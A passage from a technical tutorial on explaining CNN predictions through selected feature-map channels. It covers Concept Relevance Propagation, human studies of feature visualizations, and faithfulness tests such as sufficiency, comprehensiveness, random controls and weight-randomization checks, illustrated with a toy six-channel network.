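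The weights in Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM already include the activation, so a program can threshold them directly if it computes them for the margin instead of the class score. In ADAPT-CAM, damping lowers the weights without changing their order, so it doesn't change the top ten channels. No threshold works for Score-CAM or SIDU, because their weights don't distinguish between two channels that are active in the same place.

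In earlier layers, a threshold on channel weights only provides candidates for a search over sets of channels. For example, Ablation-CAM computes its weights by switching off one channel at a time. If two channels are redundant, switching off either one has little effect, so a threshold can discard both.

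## Showing what the selected channels respond to

To find out what a selected channel responds to, researchers usually look at where it is active in the photograph, which images activate it most, or which annotated concepts its maps match. Each of these methods can suggest the wrong pattern. Even a correct pattern shows only what activates the channel, which isn't always what the network uses it for.

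### Laying the map over the photograph

The quickest method is to enlarge the channel's map and lay it over the photograph. The result is blurry, because one cell of a 7×7 map covers 32×32 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide photograph. An activation can also depend on pixels well outside its cell, since its receptive field (the region that can affect it) may cover the whole photograph in late layers.

An overlay doesn't depend on the class either. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 that were all active on the buttons of a remote control, so a reader who saw only the overlays might have taken them for duplicates. Two of the channels, which respond to round buttons, counted in favour of "remote control". A third, which responds to keyboard keys, counted against it, and the fourth had no effect. For a photograph of a laptop, the first three had the opposite effect.

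### Images that activate the channel most

A program can also run a whole dataset through the network and display the images that activate a channel most. It must score each image by either the sum or the maximum of the channel's activations, and the choice can change what the channel appears to respond to. For one VGG-16 channel, the images with the highest sums showed maritime scenes, while those with the highest maxima mostly showed dogs' legs with long fur. The channel mattered most for classes such as coral reef and scuba diver, so the dogs were misleading. For another channel, the maximum correctly pointed to bow ties and neckties, but the sum pointed to round orange shapes. Sums favour patterns that cover a large area, such as water, and nobody knows a pattern's size in advance.

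Whole photographs also contain details that distract from what a channel responds to. One channel responds to the stripes on a bird's breast and to hair-like sparks, but a red spot on the bird's head and a blue spark on a drill are more noticeable in its example images. Achtibat and colleagues admit that these images misled them. Cropping each image to the receptive field of the strongest activation helps. For vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that features were easier to interpret when people also saw the most activated patch and class.

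When all the example images are birds, they share many features besides the one that activates the channel, so that feature is harder to identify. Adding ImageNet photographs made it easier to recognize one channel of a bird classifier as a detector of small dots and another as a detector of red spots. If a channel is polysemantic, it responds to several different patterns, and the top few images may show only one of them.

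### Synthetic images, and whether they help people

Instead of searching a dataset, a program can start with random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the channel's activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x F_k(x)$$

The result is a feature visualization. Feature inversion, which Fong and colleagues used, does something similar for a whole masked layer. The supposed advantage of feature visualization is that it separates what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, but a synthetic image could contain only eyes if eyes alone activate the channel. However, the program has to add constraints to get a recognizable picture, and these also influence what the picture shows.

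*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this advantage on channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, usually with the help of nine reference images. Each of the five conditions had 50 participants.

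Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 67% with synthetic ones (the abstract gives 68%). It was 66% to 67% with natural photographs, with a mixture of natural and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible, which requires no knowledge of the channel, would have scored 63%, about four points less than participants scored with reference images. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

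The squares were 90 pixels wide, which may be too large to distinguish an eye from a face, and synthetic images should help most with such fine distinctions. Still, an earlier study from the same group, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), also gives little reason to prefer synthetic images. Its participants chose which of two different photographs activated a channel more, and were right 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. People apparently find it easier to recognize the kind of photograph that activates a channel than to tell which part of the photograph matters.

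Even high scores on such tests may overstate what people understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes a related test that also shows people images that barely activate the unit. In the paper's example, these images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so a person can pick the right answer without being able to say what the unit does detect. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features of an image generator, relies on visual inspection because researchers have not agreed on a metric for interpretability.

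### Labels from annotated concepts

Network Dissection (2017) labels channels using annotated images instead of human inspection. It enlarges a channel's map, measures how well the active region overlaps with regions that people have marked as, for example, "grass" or "wheel", and gives the channel the label with the best match. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) uses Broden, the annotated dataset from that work, to interpret a model of how people judge image quality. For each dimension of the model, it takes the 20 channels with the largest weights, finds the three best concepts for each channel and adds up the results.

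The labels can only come from the annotated list of concepts. One VGG-16 channel was most relevant to strawberries, ambulances and hens, which all have red parts, so a list of objects without colours would give it a misleading label. Labelling also requires more than one image, since channels that are active in the same place in a single image would match the same concept. A label based on overlap describes where the channel is active but doesn't show how the network uses it.

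### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues first posted in 2022, locates a channel's contribution to a particular prediction. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by interrupting the backward pass at the chosen layer, setting the relevance of all unselected channels to zero and then continuing to the pixels:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\;\delta_j\, R_j$$

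Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. CRP does not switch off any channels in the forward pass. The resulting conditional heatmap shows the parts of the photograph through which the selected channel affected the score.

In the six-channel network, LRP assigns the channels relevances of 4, 3, 1, −2, 0.5 and 0 for class A. To explain channel 2, CRP keeps the 3 and discards the rest. With the basic LRP rule and no biases, the pixels of the conditional heatmap add up to 3. The conditional heatmaps for all six channels add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, so CRP recovers the parts that the ordinary heatmap merges. Channel 1 has the same conditional heatmap for A as for B, so the difference between the two is zero at every pixel, as expected for a channel that doesn't contribute to the margin.

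#### Choosing examples by relevance

A conditional heatmap doesn't show what the channel responds to, so CRP also selects example images. Its method, relevance maximization, ranks a dataset's images by the channel's relevance to a class instead of by its activation. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0, a-b)$. An image with $a = 10$ and $b = 12$ gives zero, so channel $a$ has no relevance even though it is highly active. An image with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$ gives 4, so $a$ receives positive relevance if the class score depends on this output. Relevance maximization then ranks the second image above the first, even though $a$ is less active in it.

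If the last layer is linear and the backward pass starts from the class score, the two rankings agree for any one class to which the channel has a positive weight. The choice of ranking therefore matters more in earlier layers or when the examples come from several classes.

One VGG-16 channel was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant to alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which were typically grey. An ambulance photograph activated it most, but there it ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total relevance. It ranked second, with 5.1%, on the alligator photograph where it was most relevant.

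Another channel was most active on thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but the examples chosen by relevance mostly showed writing. This led Achtibat and colleagues to discover a flaw in ImageNet: photographs of safes, whistles, mops, screws and several other classes carry similar watermarks. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark in a photograph of a safe, one after another, and found that these channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it.

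The same channel also helps the network recognize a puma by its whiskers. A reader who saw only the examples of writing would misunderstand the channel's role in a photograph of a puma, so the examples should come from the predicted class. Examples chosen by relevance can leave out other patterns that activate the channel, and they depend on the version of LRP. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both examples chosen by relevance and examples chosen by activation.

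Collecting examples for all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 from 50,000 images took 21 to 27 minutes, and cropping and masking them took another 28 to 50 minutes. Computing the explanation of a prediction then took less than a second, but interpreting it can take much longer. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, but the examples did not make clear what those channels responded to.

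#### The human study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people notice that a network relies on an irrelevant feature. They trained one VGG-16 to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it. The study had 125 participants, 25 for each method, and each judged from 14 explanations whether the border had affected the prediction. In the table, SHAP refers to a heatmap drawn from approximate Shapley values for image regions.

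| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

CRP's advantage is large, but part of it may come from text labels. Participants in the CRP group saw four channels with heatmaps and examples, plus a short label for each. Software suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where necessary. A label that mentioned a border would have almost revealed the answer. A group that saw the same channels without labels would have shown how much the labels contributed.

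People rated CRP the least clear, although it helped them most. They were most confident when using integrated gradients, even though they performed close to chance with it. This is another reason to be cautious about the satisfaction ratings in the bird study.

### Checking channels against known DNA motifs

Biologists have an independent list of patterns that a CNN trained on DNA should learn, the short motifs that regulatory proteins bind to. No such list exists for photographs. In October 2026, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* used known motifs to check a CNN that takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 cell types. The hierarchical test selected 112 of the network's 352 channels across five layers. CRP then showed which letters each channel responded to, and the researchers compared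 the recurring patterns with JASPAR, a motif database.

Many of the matches made biological sense. First-layer units relevant to the endoderm, the embryo's inner layer, matched the motif of GATA2, a protein with a known role there. Units relevant to nerve cells often matched motifs of the SOX family. The network was trained without any information about motifs, so the matches are better evidence than a person's impression of a few photographs. But the main results don't compare the selected units with the other 240, so they don't show whether selection made matches more likely.

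A match also doesn't show that a unit was worth selecting. In one simulation, a network had 32 units, each of which detected a random eight-letter pattern. The network used 16 of them, but only eight of those detected patterns that affected the true outcome, and the other eight were shortcuts. In one run, the eight units with the highest relevance included five shortcuts, and the shortcuts' patterns looked just as clean as the others. The hierarchical test selected exactly the eight units whose patterns affected the outcome.

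A test for information about the true outcome can leave out shortcuts that the network uses. That is the right result for someone studying biology, but an explanation of the prediction should include those shortcuts because the network uses them. The paper calls its maps and motif matches descriptive, and its error guarantee covers only the selection of units.

### Presenting a subset

The number of channels to show is a compromise between completeness and readability. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues needed 58 of 512 channels on average to cover 85% of the relevance, and 100 to cover 95%. Switching off just the 14 most relevant channels cut the network's confidence by 85%, but even 14 sets of examples are a lot to study for one photograph.

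Five channels are more manageable, but they can leave most of the score unexplained. In one explanation of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel held 5.8% of the relevance, so the top five could cover at most 29%. The presentation should state the share that the displayed channels cover. Combining similar channels can shorten the list, but only if they affect the prediction in the same direction, which the button channels do not.

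For a close call, the channels should appear in order of their contribution to the margin, with those that count against the prediction listed separately. The six-channel network's prediction of A over B would look like this:

| Channel | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| For A: channel 2 | +3 |
| Against A: channel 4 | −3 |
| All channels not shown | +0.5 |
| Margin | +0.5 |

Without the second row, channel 2 would seem enough to explain the prediction. The third row shows that the two displayed channels cancel out and that the remaining lead comes from elsewhere.

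Each channel in the list needs a conditional heatmap of the photograph and several cropped natural images, mainly ones where the channel was relevant to the predicted class. A few images chosen by activation alone can reveal other patterns that the channel responds to. Synthetic images are optional because they added little in the human tests. A short label makes the list easier to read, but it should appear next to the images so that the reader can disagree with it.

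## Testing whether the selected channels carry the prediction

A subset of feature maps is faithful if it consists of the channels the network used for this prediction. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Clear pictures of what the channels respond to can make a subset plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the prediction.

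A full check has five steps: keeping only the selected channels, switching off only those channels, repeating both tests with random channels, tracking the score as channels are switched on or off in ranked order, and rerunning the selection on a network with random weights.

### Keeping the subset and switching it off

*ERASER* has a measure for each of the first two steps. It applies them to words in a text, but they carry over to channels. Let $N$ be all the channels in the layer, and let $p(T)$ be the probability of the originally predicted class when only the channels in $T$ are on and the rest are at zero. For a subset $S$,

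$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = p(N) - p(S)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = p(N) - p(N \setminus S)$$

Sufficiency is how much the probability drops when only the subset is left on, so despite the name, a low value suggests that the subset carries the prediction. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability drops when only the subset is turned off, so here a high value suggests the same. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng et al., 2023) applies the same two interventions to a CNN's filters but divides the results by $p(N)$.

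In the six-channel network, $p(N)$ is 0.622 for class A:

| Subset | Probability of A, subset kept alone | Probability of A, subset off | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0.953 | 0.076 | −0.330 | 0.547 |
| {1} | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.122 | 0 |
| {5} | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.122 |
| {4} | 0.047 | 0.971 | 0.575 | −0.348 |
| {1, 2} | 0.953 | 0.076 | −0.330 | 0.547 |

Channel 2 passes both tests. Channel 1 fails both, although it contributes the most to A's score, because it supports B just as much.

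Dividing by $p(N)$ can hide this failure. Channel 1 alone keeps 0.5/0.622, or 80%, of the original probability, but switching off the whole layer also leaves A at 0.5, so the comparison should always include the empty set.

The negative sufficiency of {2} means the other channels, on balance, opposed the prediction. The negative comprehensiveness of {4} means removing channel 4 makes the network more confident, which counts against listing it as support for A. Neither measure reveals when a set includes a channel that does nothing. In the last row, adding channel 1 to {2} changes neither number, so a program should also drop each member in turn to find such channels.

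Recording the margin as well as the label helps, because a single image's label either changes or doesn't, which hides how far the prediction moved. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) finds the same problem in language models, where right-or-wrong accuracy loses information when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For {2}, the margin goes from 0.5 to 3 in the first test and to −2.5 in the second, so neither result is near zero, where the label changes.

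### Comparing the subset with random channels

Switching off any 50 channels may damage a prediction, and in some layers almost any 200 may be enough to keep it. A size-matched random control measures how much of the result comes from the number of channels alone. The program draws $R$ random sets of the same size, runs the same test on each, and counts the $r$ sets that do at least as well as the selected one. The chance of such a result from a random choice is then about

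$$\frac{r+1}{R+1}$$

In the six-channel network, keeping only one of the five channels other than channel 2 leaves A at 0.434 on average, and switching one of them off leaves it at 0.668. Channel 2 does far better on both tests, but a random pick would also select it one time in six. A layer with 512 channels allows a much stricter comparison.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows why it matters to compare a selection with random ones. It kept six of the 16 attention heads in a network that classifies particle jets. The reduced network scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of them matched or beat the selected set. Although the selected set beat most of the random sets, much of the performance did not depend on which heads were kept.

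Randomly chosen channels can be too easy a control even when their number matches the selection, because many channels are nearly inactive on any one image and switching off ten of them may remove very little. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which removes features from a language model, therefore adds random features until they account for about as much activation as the selected ones. In the six-channel network, {3, 5} and {4, 5} each have the same total activation as channel 2. Switching off {3, 5} leaves A at 0.5 and switching off {4, 5} leaves it at 0.953, while switching off channel 2 leaves it at 0.076, so the amount of activation removed doesn't explain channel 2's effect.

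Even a subset that outperforms random channels may carry nothing specific to the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a group of neurons in a language model that did better than random neurons but, when compared with a control that used activations from other questions, showed no sign of carrying information about the questions under test. For a CNN, one could replace the selected channels' activations with those from a photograph of another class. If the prediction stays the same, it doesn't depend on how those channels responded to the original photograph.

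*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also chooses heads on one set of examples and tests them on another. On the new examples, the five best heads had a clearly larger effect than 1,000 random draws (p = 0.001). But their effect was only weakly specific to the task being studied, compared with an arithmetic task (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun). An explanation of one image has no second set of examples to test on. If a search kept adding channels until the prediction held, its result is guaranteed to pass the first test, so the switching-off test is more informative.

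### Adding and removing channels in ranked order

If the selection method also ranks the channels, the whole ranking can be checked by running the insertion and deletion tests used for heatmaps on channels instead of pixels. For insertion, the program starts with every channel off and switches them on from the highest-ranked down; for deletion, it starts with every channel on and switches them off in the same order. It records the probability after each step.

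In the table, ranking the six channels by contribution to the margin gives the order 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 4, and ranking them by contribution to A's score gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4.

| Channels switched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, ranked by margin | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.622 | 0.851 |
| On, ranked by score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.622 | 0.781 |
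| Off, ranked by margin | 0.622 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.198 |
| Off, ranked by score | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.284 |

A common summary subtracts the average of the second curve from the average of the first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses it for heatmaps. Here it gives 0.653 for the margin ranking and 0.497 for the score ranking. The summary does not show that the last step of the curves reverses direction in all four rows, because channel 4 opposes A.

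In a real layer, the early steps matter most because a list of 300 channels is too long to read. *ERASER* averages its scores over only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and reports the same averages for random rankings. On a dataset of factual claims, a ranking by attention and a random ranking both had an average sufficiency of 0.122, which would look fairly good without the comparison.

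CNN heatmaps can fail in the same way. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, where a lower average is better. The average was 0.486 for a ResNet, slightly better than the 0.498 for random orders, but 0.544 for a DenseNet, worse than the 0.508 for random orders.

Even an excellent pixel curve can't replace a channel curve. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized heatmaps directly for the pixel insertion score. For each image, they also switched off channels in the last convolutional block of a VGG16 or a ResNet50, each time choosing the one that lowered the class's probability most, until the probability fell below half its original value. With those channels off, the optimized heatmaps kept about 80% of their insertion score. The highlighted pixels could therefore produce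 the prediction through channels other than those that supported it on the original image.

### Rerunning the selection on random weights

The last step tests the selection method rather than one subset. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and redrew the heatmaps each time. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. An explanation that stays the same after the network has lost what it learned can't be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those of guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed.

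More recent methods can fail the test too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* ran it on medical images and found that heatmaps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM still had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with the originals, although the network could no longer classify anything.

The program reruns the selection on the randomized network and counts how many channels appear in both the original and new subsets. Two random sets of ten channels out of 512 share 0.2 on average. Ranking channels by pooled activation fails this test when only the later layers are randomized, because the activations and the resulting subset stay the same.

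Even a good method can be expected to select some of the same channels after the weights are randomized. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that strongly active channels tend to contribute strongly under random weights as well. Suppose the six-channel network gets random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If channel 1, with a pooled activation of 4, contributes positively, channel 5, with an activation of 1, contributes more only about 8% of the time. Channel 6 is inactive, so it never contributes. In a ResNet, randomizing one layer may also change little because the shortcut carries the old activations past it.

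A large change doesn't show that a method is good either, since a method that picks channels at random would pass with the best possible result. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. Failing can rule out a selection method, but passing is only weak evidence for the subset it selects.

### Sufficient channels that the network can do without

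A subset can pass the first test and fail the second because other channels duplicate it. Suppose the six-channel network had a seventh channel identical to channel 2. The margin would be 3.5, and either copy alone would be sufficient, keeping A at 0.953. Switching off one copy would leave A at 0.622, so the prediction would hold and neither copy would be necessary. Switching off both would lower A to 0.076.

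The reverse happens when a later layer needs two channels together, as with $\min(a, b)$, where each channel is necessary but neither is sufficient on its own. Failing one test therefore doesn't make a subset wrong, but it limits what we can claim about it.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found extensive redundancy among neurons. It selected neurons that help distinguish AI-written text from human text, then replaced their activations with averages. Accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points for one of the six text generators, but by at most about 0.1 points for the other five, roughly as little as when random neurons were replaced. The classifier used all 9,216 neurons, and thousands of those left unchanged carried related information.

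CNN channels may overlap in a similar way. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reconstructed images from single channels in the late layers of four CNNs. Each reconstruction retained much of the whole scene, while texture and colour differed between channels. This makes duplication plausible, but the classifier can still use two channels with similar information differently.

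If switching off a sufficient subset doesn't change the prediction, the natural next step is to search the remaining channels for a second sufficient subset and then switch off both. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that many groups of neurons split into two separate parts that could each produce the effect alone. It recommends reporting the sizes of the sufficient subsets and the original margin, because almost any channel looks necessary when the margin is small, as channel 5 did in the six-channel network.

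### Removing units from scene classifiers

The best-known tests of this kind on CNNs measure accuracy on whole classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off single channels (units) in networks that included an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that units specialized in one class mattered little for overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this but found large effects on particular classes. Switching off one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

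They then removed several units per class, at each step choosing the unit whose removal reduced the class's accuracy the most. Removing five units from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate validation images, so chance patterns in the validation images could not affect the ranking. Accuracy for a class measures how well the network distinguishes that class from all others, and guessing would give 50%.

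| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for the ski resort class respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The result also holds on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

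This is strong evidence that about 20 units per class are both necessary and nearly sufficient. The test is also stricter than the recall measurement for the bird classifier, because a network that answered "ski resort" to every photograph would score only 50%.

This result doesn't show that the network used those 20 units for any particular ski resort photograph. A photograph taken indoors may contain no snow or mountains, and units that are inactive on it can't have supported its prediction. Likewise, the 15-point loss for bedrooms means that most correct bedroom predictions stayed correct without the bed unit. In the six-channel network, a list of channels for class A would probably include channel 2, but switching off channel 2 doesn't change the prediction for an image in which channel 5 supplies the same evidence.

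Averages can also miss a channel that decides the prediction for one unusual image. Accuracy measures how often the network is right, but people often want an explanation because it got an image wrong. Class-level results are useful for finding candidate channels, but the tests have to be run again on the image being explained.

### When the measures disagree

Two good measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number, and is the average squared difference between the change in score predicted from those numbers and the actual change.

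Their proof uses four features, which could be channels, and a score of 20 with all of them on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three explanations below give each feature a number, and the selected pair is the two features with the highest numbers.

| Numbers given to the features | Selected pair | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
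|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first exactly predicts how the score changes when any single feature is changed, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1. This happens because the features interact, so the effect of a pair can't be predicted from their separate effects. Opposing evidence isn't the cause, since no feature in the example ever lowers the score.

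Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the measures test different claims, not because of measurement errors. A measure may test whether the numbers predict changes in the score, whether the selected features are enough for the prediction, or whether the prediction depends on them. They compare eight measures, which differ in which altered inputs they examine, what they count as a good response and how they combine the results. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine any of these choices.

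They therefore advise starting from what the explanation claims and what people will use it for, and publishing the reasons along with the measure. They try this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The purpose of a notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, rather than with an ideal customer, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility for the refusal among factors that matter only in combination. The approach narrows the options but doesn't always leave just one.

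Sufficiency tests whether the selected feature maps are enough to produce the network's prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction would change without them. If the explanation lists each channel's contribution, those values should predict how switching off channels changes the output, and infidelity measures the error.

Even then, the definition of sufficiency can reverse a ranking. By the formula above, {2} ranks above {5} in the six-channel network because it raises the probability of A to 0.953. But if the subset is supposed to reproduce the original output, {5} does so exactly, leaving A at 0.622, while {2} misses by 0.330. {2} scores higher on comprehensiveness, 0.547 to 0.122, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to know what kept the network from predicting B.

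## How a subset can pass the tests and still mislead

Channel 5 of the six-channel network passes both standard tests. Keeping only that channel gives A a probability of 0.622, the same as in the full network, and removing it makes the classes tie. But it contributes only 0.5 of A's 6.5 points, and it adds one sixth as much to the margin as channel 2 does.

The exact match is a coincidence. Channel 2 adds 3 to the margin, channel 4 subtracts 3, and channels 1, 3 and 6 add nothing, so the channels outside the subset cancel out. Of the 64 subsets, the 16 that contain channel 5 and either both or neither of channels 2 and 4 all give 0.622. Reproducing the output is therefore weak evidence that a subset contains the channels the network used.

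A second image can expose the coincidence. When channel 1 supplies all 28 units in the shared cell and channel 2 supplies none, the full network predicts B by a margin of 2.5. Channel 5 has not changed, so {5} still gives A a probability of 0.622. Its margin matched the full network's exactly on the first image but is off by 3 on the second. Channels 2 and 4 together are off by only 0.5 on each image, with margins of 0 and −3 instead of 0.5 and −2.5. A subset that matches the output but contributes little to it in the intact network may match it only by coincidence. Comparing the subset's margin with the full network's on slightly altered versions of the photograph can test for this.

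Channel 4 causes a different problem because, on its own, it makes B win with a probability of 95.3%, although the full network predicts A. Similarly, the selector for red-winged blackbirds made the network predict that species for 99.1% of test images. Running the same selection for a rival class exposes this problem. Here, {2} gives A the same 95.3% probability that {4} gives B, so sufficiency alone is not enough to identify which class the full network predicted.

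### Units that were inactive on the original image

Searches that mask several layers can go wrong in another way, by selecting units that did nothing on the original image. Khakzar and colleagues studied this in their 2021 work on critical pathways, meaning the parts of a network that a response to one image depends on. They start from what they call the pruning objective:

$$\min_m\ L\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert m \rVert_0 \le \kappa$$

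Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $a$ holds the activations of all units, and the mask $m$ is 1 for each unit that stays on and 0 for the rest. $L$ measures how far the output moves, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of units that may stay on. The objective is a search for a small sufficient subset across the whole network. It compares only outputs, so it doesn't account for what each unit did before masking.

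A four-unit network is enough to show the problem. The first layer has activations $a = 4$ and $b = 3$. The second layer computes $e = \max(0, a-b)$ and $d = \max(0, b-a)$, and the class score is $3e + d$.

| Units kept | $e$ | $d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $a$ and $e$ | 4 | off | 12 |
| $b$ and $d$ | off | 3 | 3 |

On the original image, $a$ produces the whole score by activating $e$, while $b$ lowers the score and $a$ keeps $d$ inactive. When $a$ is removed, $d$ becomes active. Keeping only $b$ and $d$ therefore reproduces the score exactly, while keeping only $a$ and $e$, which produced it, misses by 9. A search that only compares outputs would wrongly choose $b$ and $d$.

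Khakzar and colleagues prove that an inactive unit has a Shapley value of zero if the reference value is zero, because switching it off changes nothing in any combination of units. They then wrote a deliberately bad greedy algorithm to find out how many inactive units a solution can contain. It repeatedly ranks units by the absolute value of gradient times activation and removes the lowest. But it skips every unit that scores zero, including the inactive units that an ordinary version would remove first. The inactive units therefore stay in the network, and some become active as other units are removed.

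In a test on a VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units, about 69% of the units that the bad algorithm kept had been inactive on the original image. The share was about 8% for distillation guided routing with all gates starting at 1, as in the original method. Every pruning method tested kept some inactive units, whether it kept 1%, 10% or 20% of the network.

The 69% came from an algorithm designed to fail, so it shows how badly a solution to the objective can misrepresent the network. The 8% is a better guide to how often an ordinary search goes wrong, though it also depends on the starting point. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected units overlapped much less with those that contributed to the original response. Khakzar and colleagues think starting at 1 keeps the search near the network's original state, which would explain why Wang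 and colleagues found meaningful paths.

#### Selecting by contribution

They solve this by ranking units by contribution, using either the absolute value of gradient times activation or integrated gradients. Both scores are multiplied by the activation, so an inactive unit gets zero and can't pass a positive cut-off. In the four-unit example, gradient times activation is 12 for $a$, −9 for $b$, 3 for $e$ and 0 for $d$.

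One supporting test generated an image that maximizes the network's response while only the selected units are on. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of the units kept, selection by contribution produced an image with recognizable figs. The pruning methods produced images that looked like noise, except for distillation guided routing with gates starting at 1. In a photograph of a bird, the top unit by contribution in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye. These are single examples, but they agree with the counts of inactive units.

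The other tests concern heatmaps. Khakzar and colleagues make one by holding every unit outside the pathway at its original value and computing the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. They remove the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, retrain the network and measure its accuracy, which should fall if those pixels were useful. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 for pathways chosen by integrated gradients and 0.741 for integrated gradients computed directly on pixels (lower is better). On bird photographs, the figures were 0.099 and 0.242. The heatmaps also changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, as they should.

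This is indirect evidence for the pathways. Grad-CAM did about as well in the retraining test, with 0.584 and 0.096, although it doesn't select a subset. Holding the other units at their original values prevents inactive units from becoming active, but it also leaves the output unchanged by design, so it can't test whether the pathway is sufficient.

### Masking a single layer

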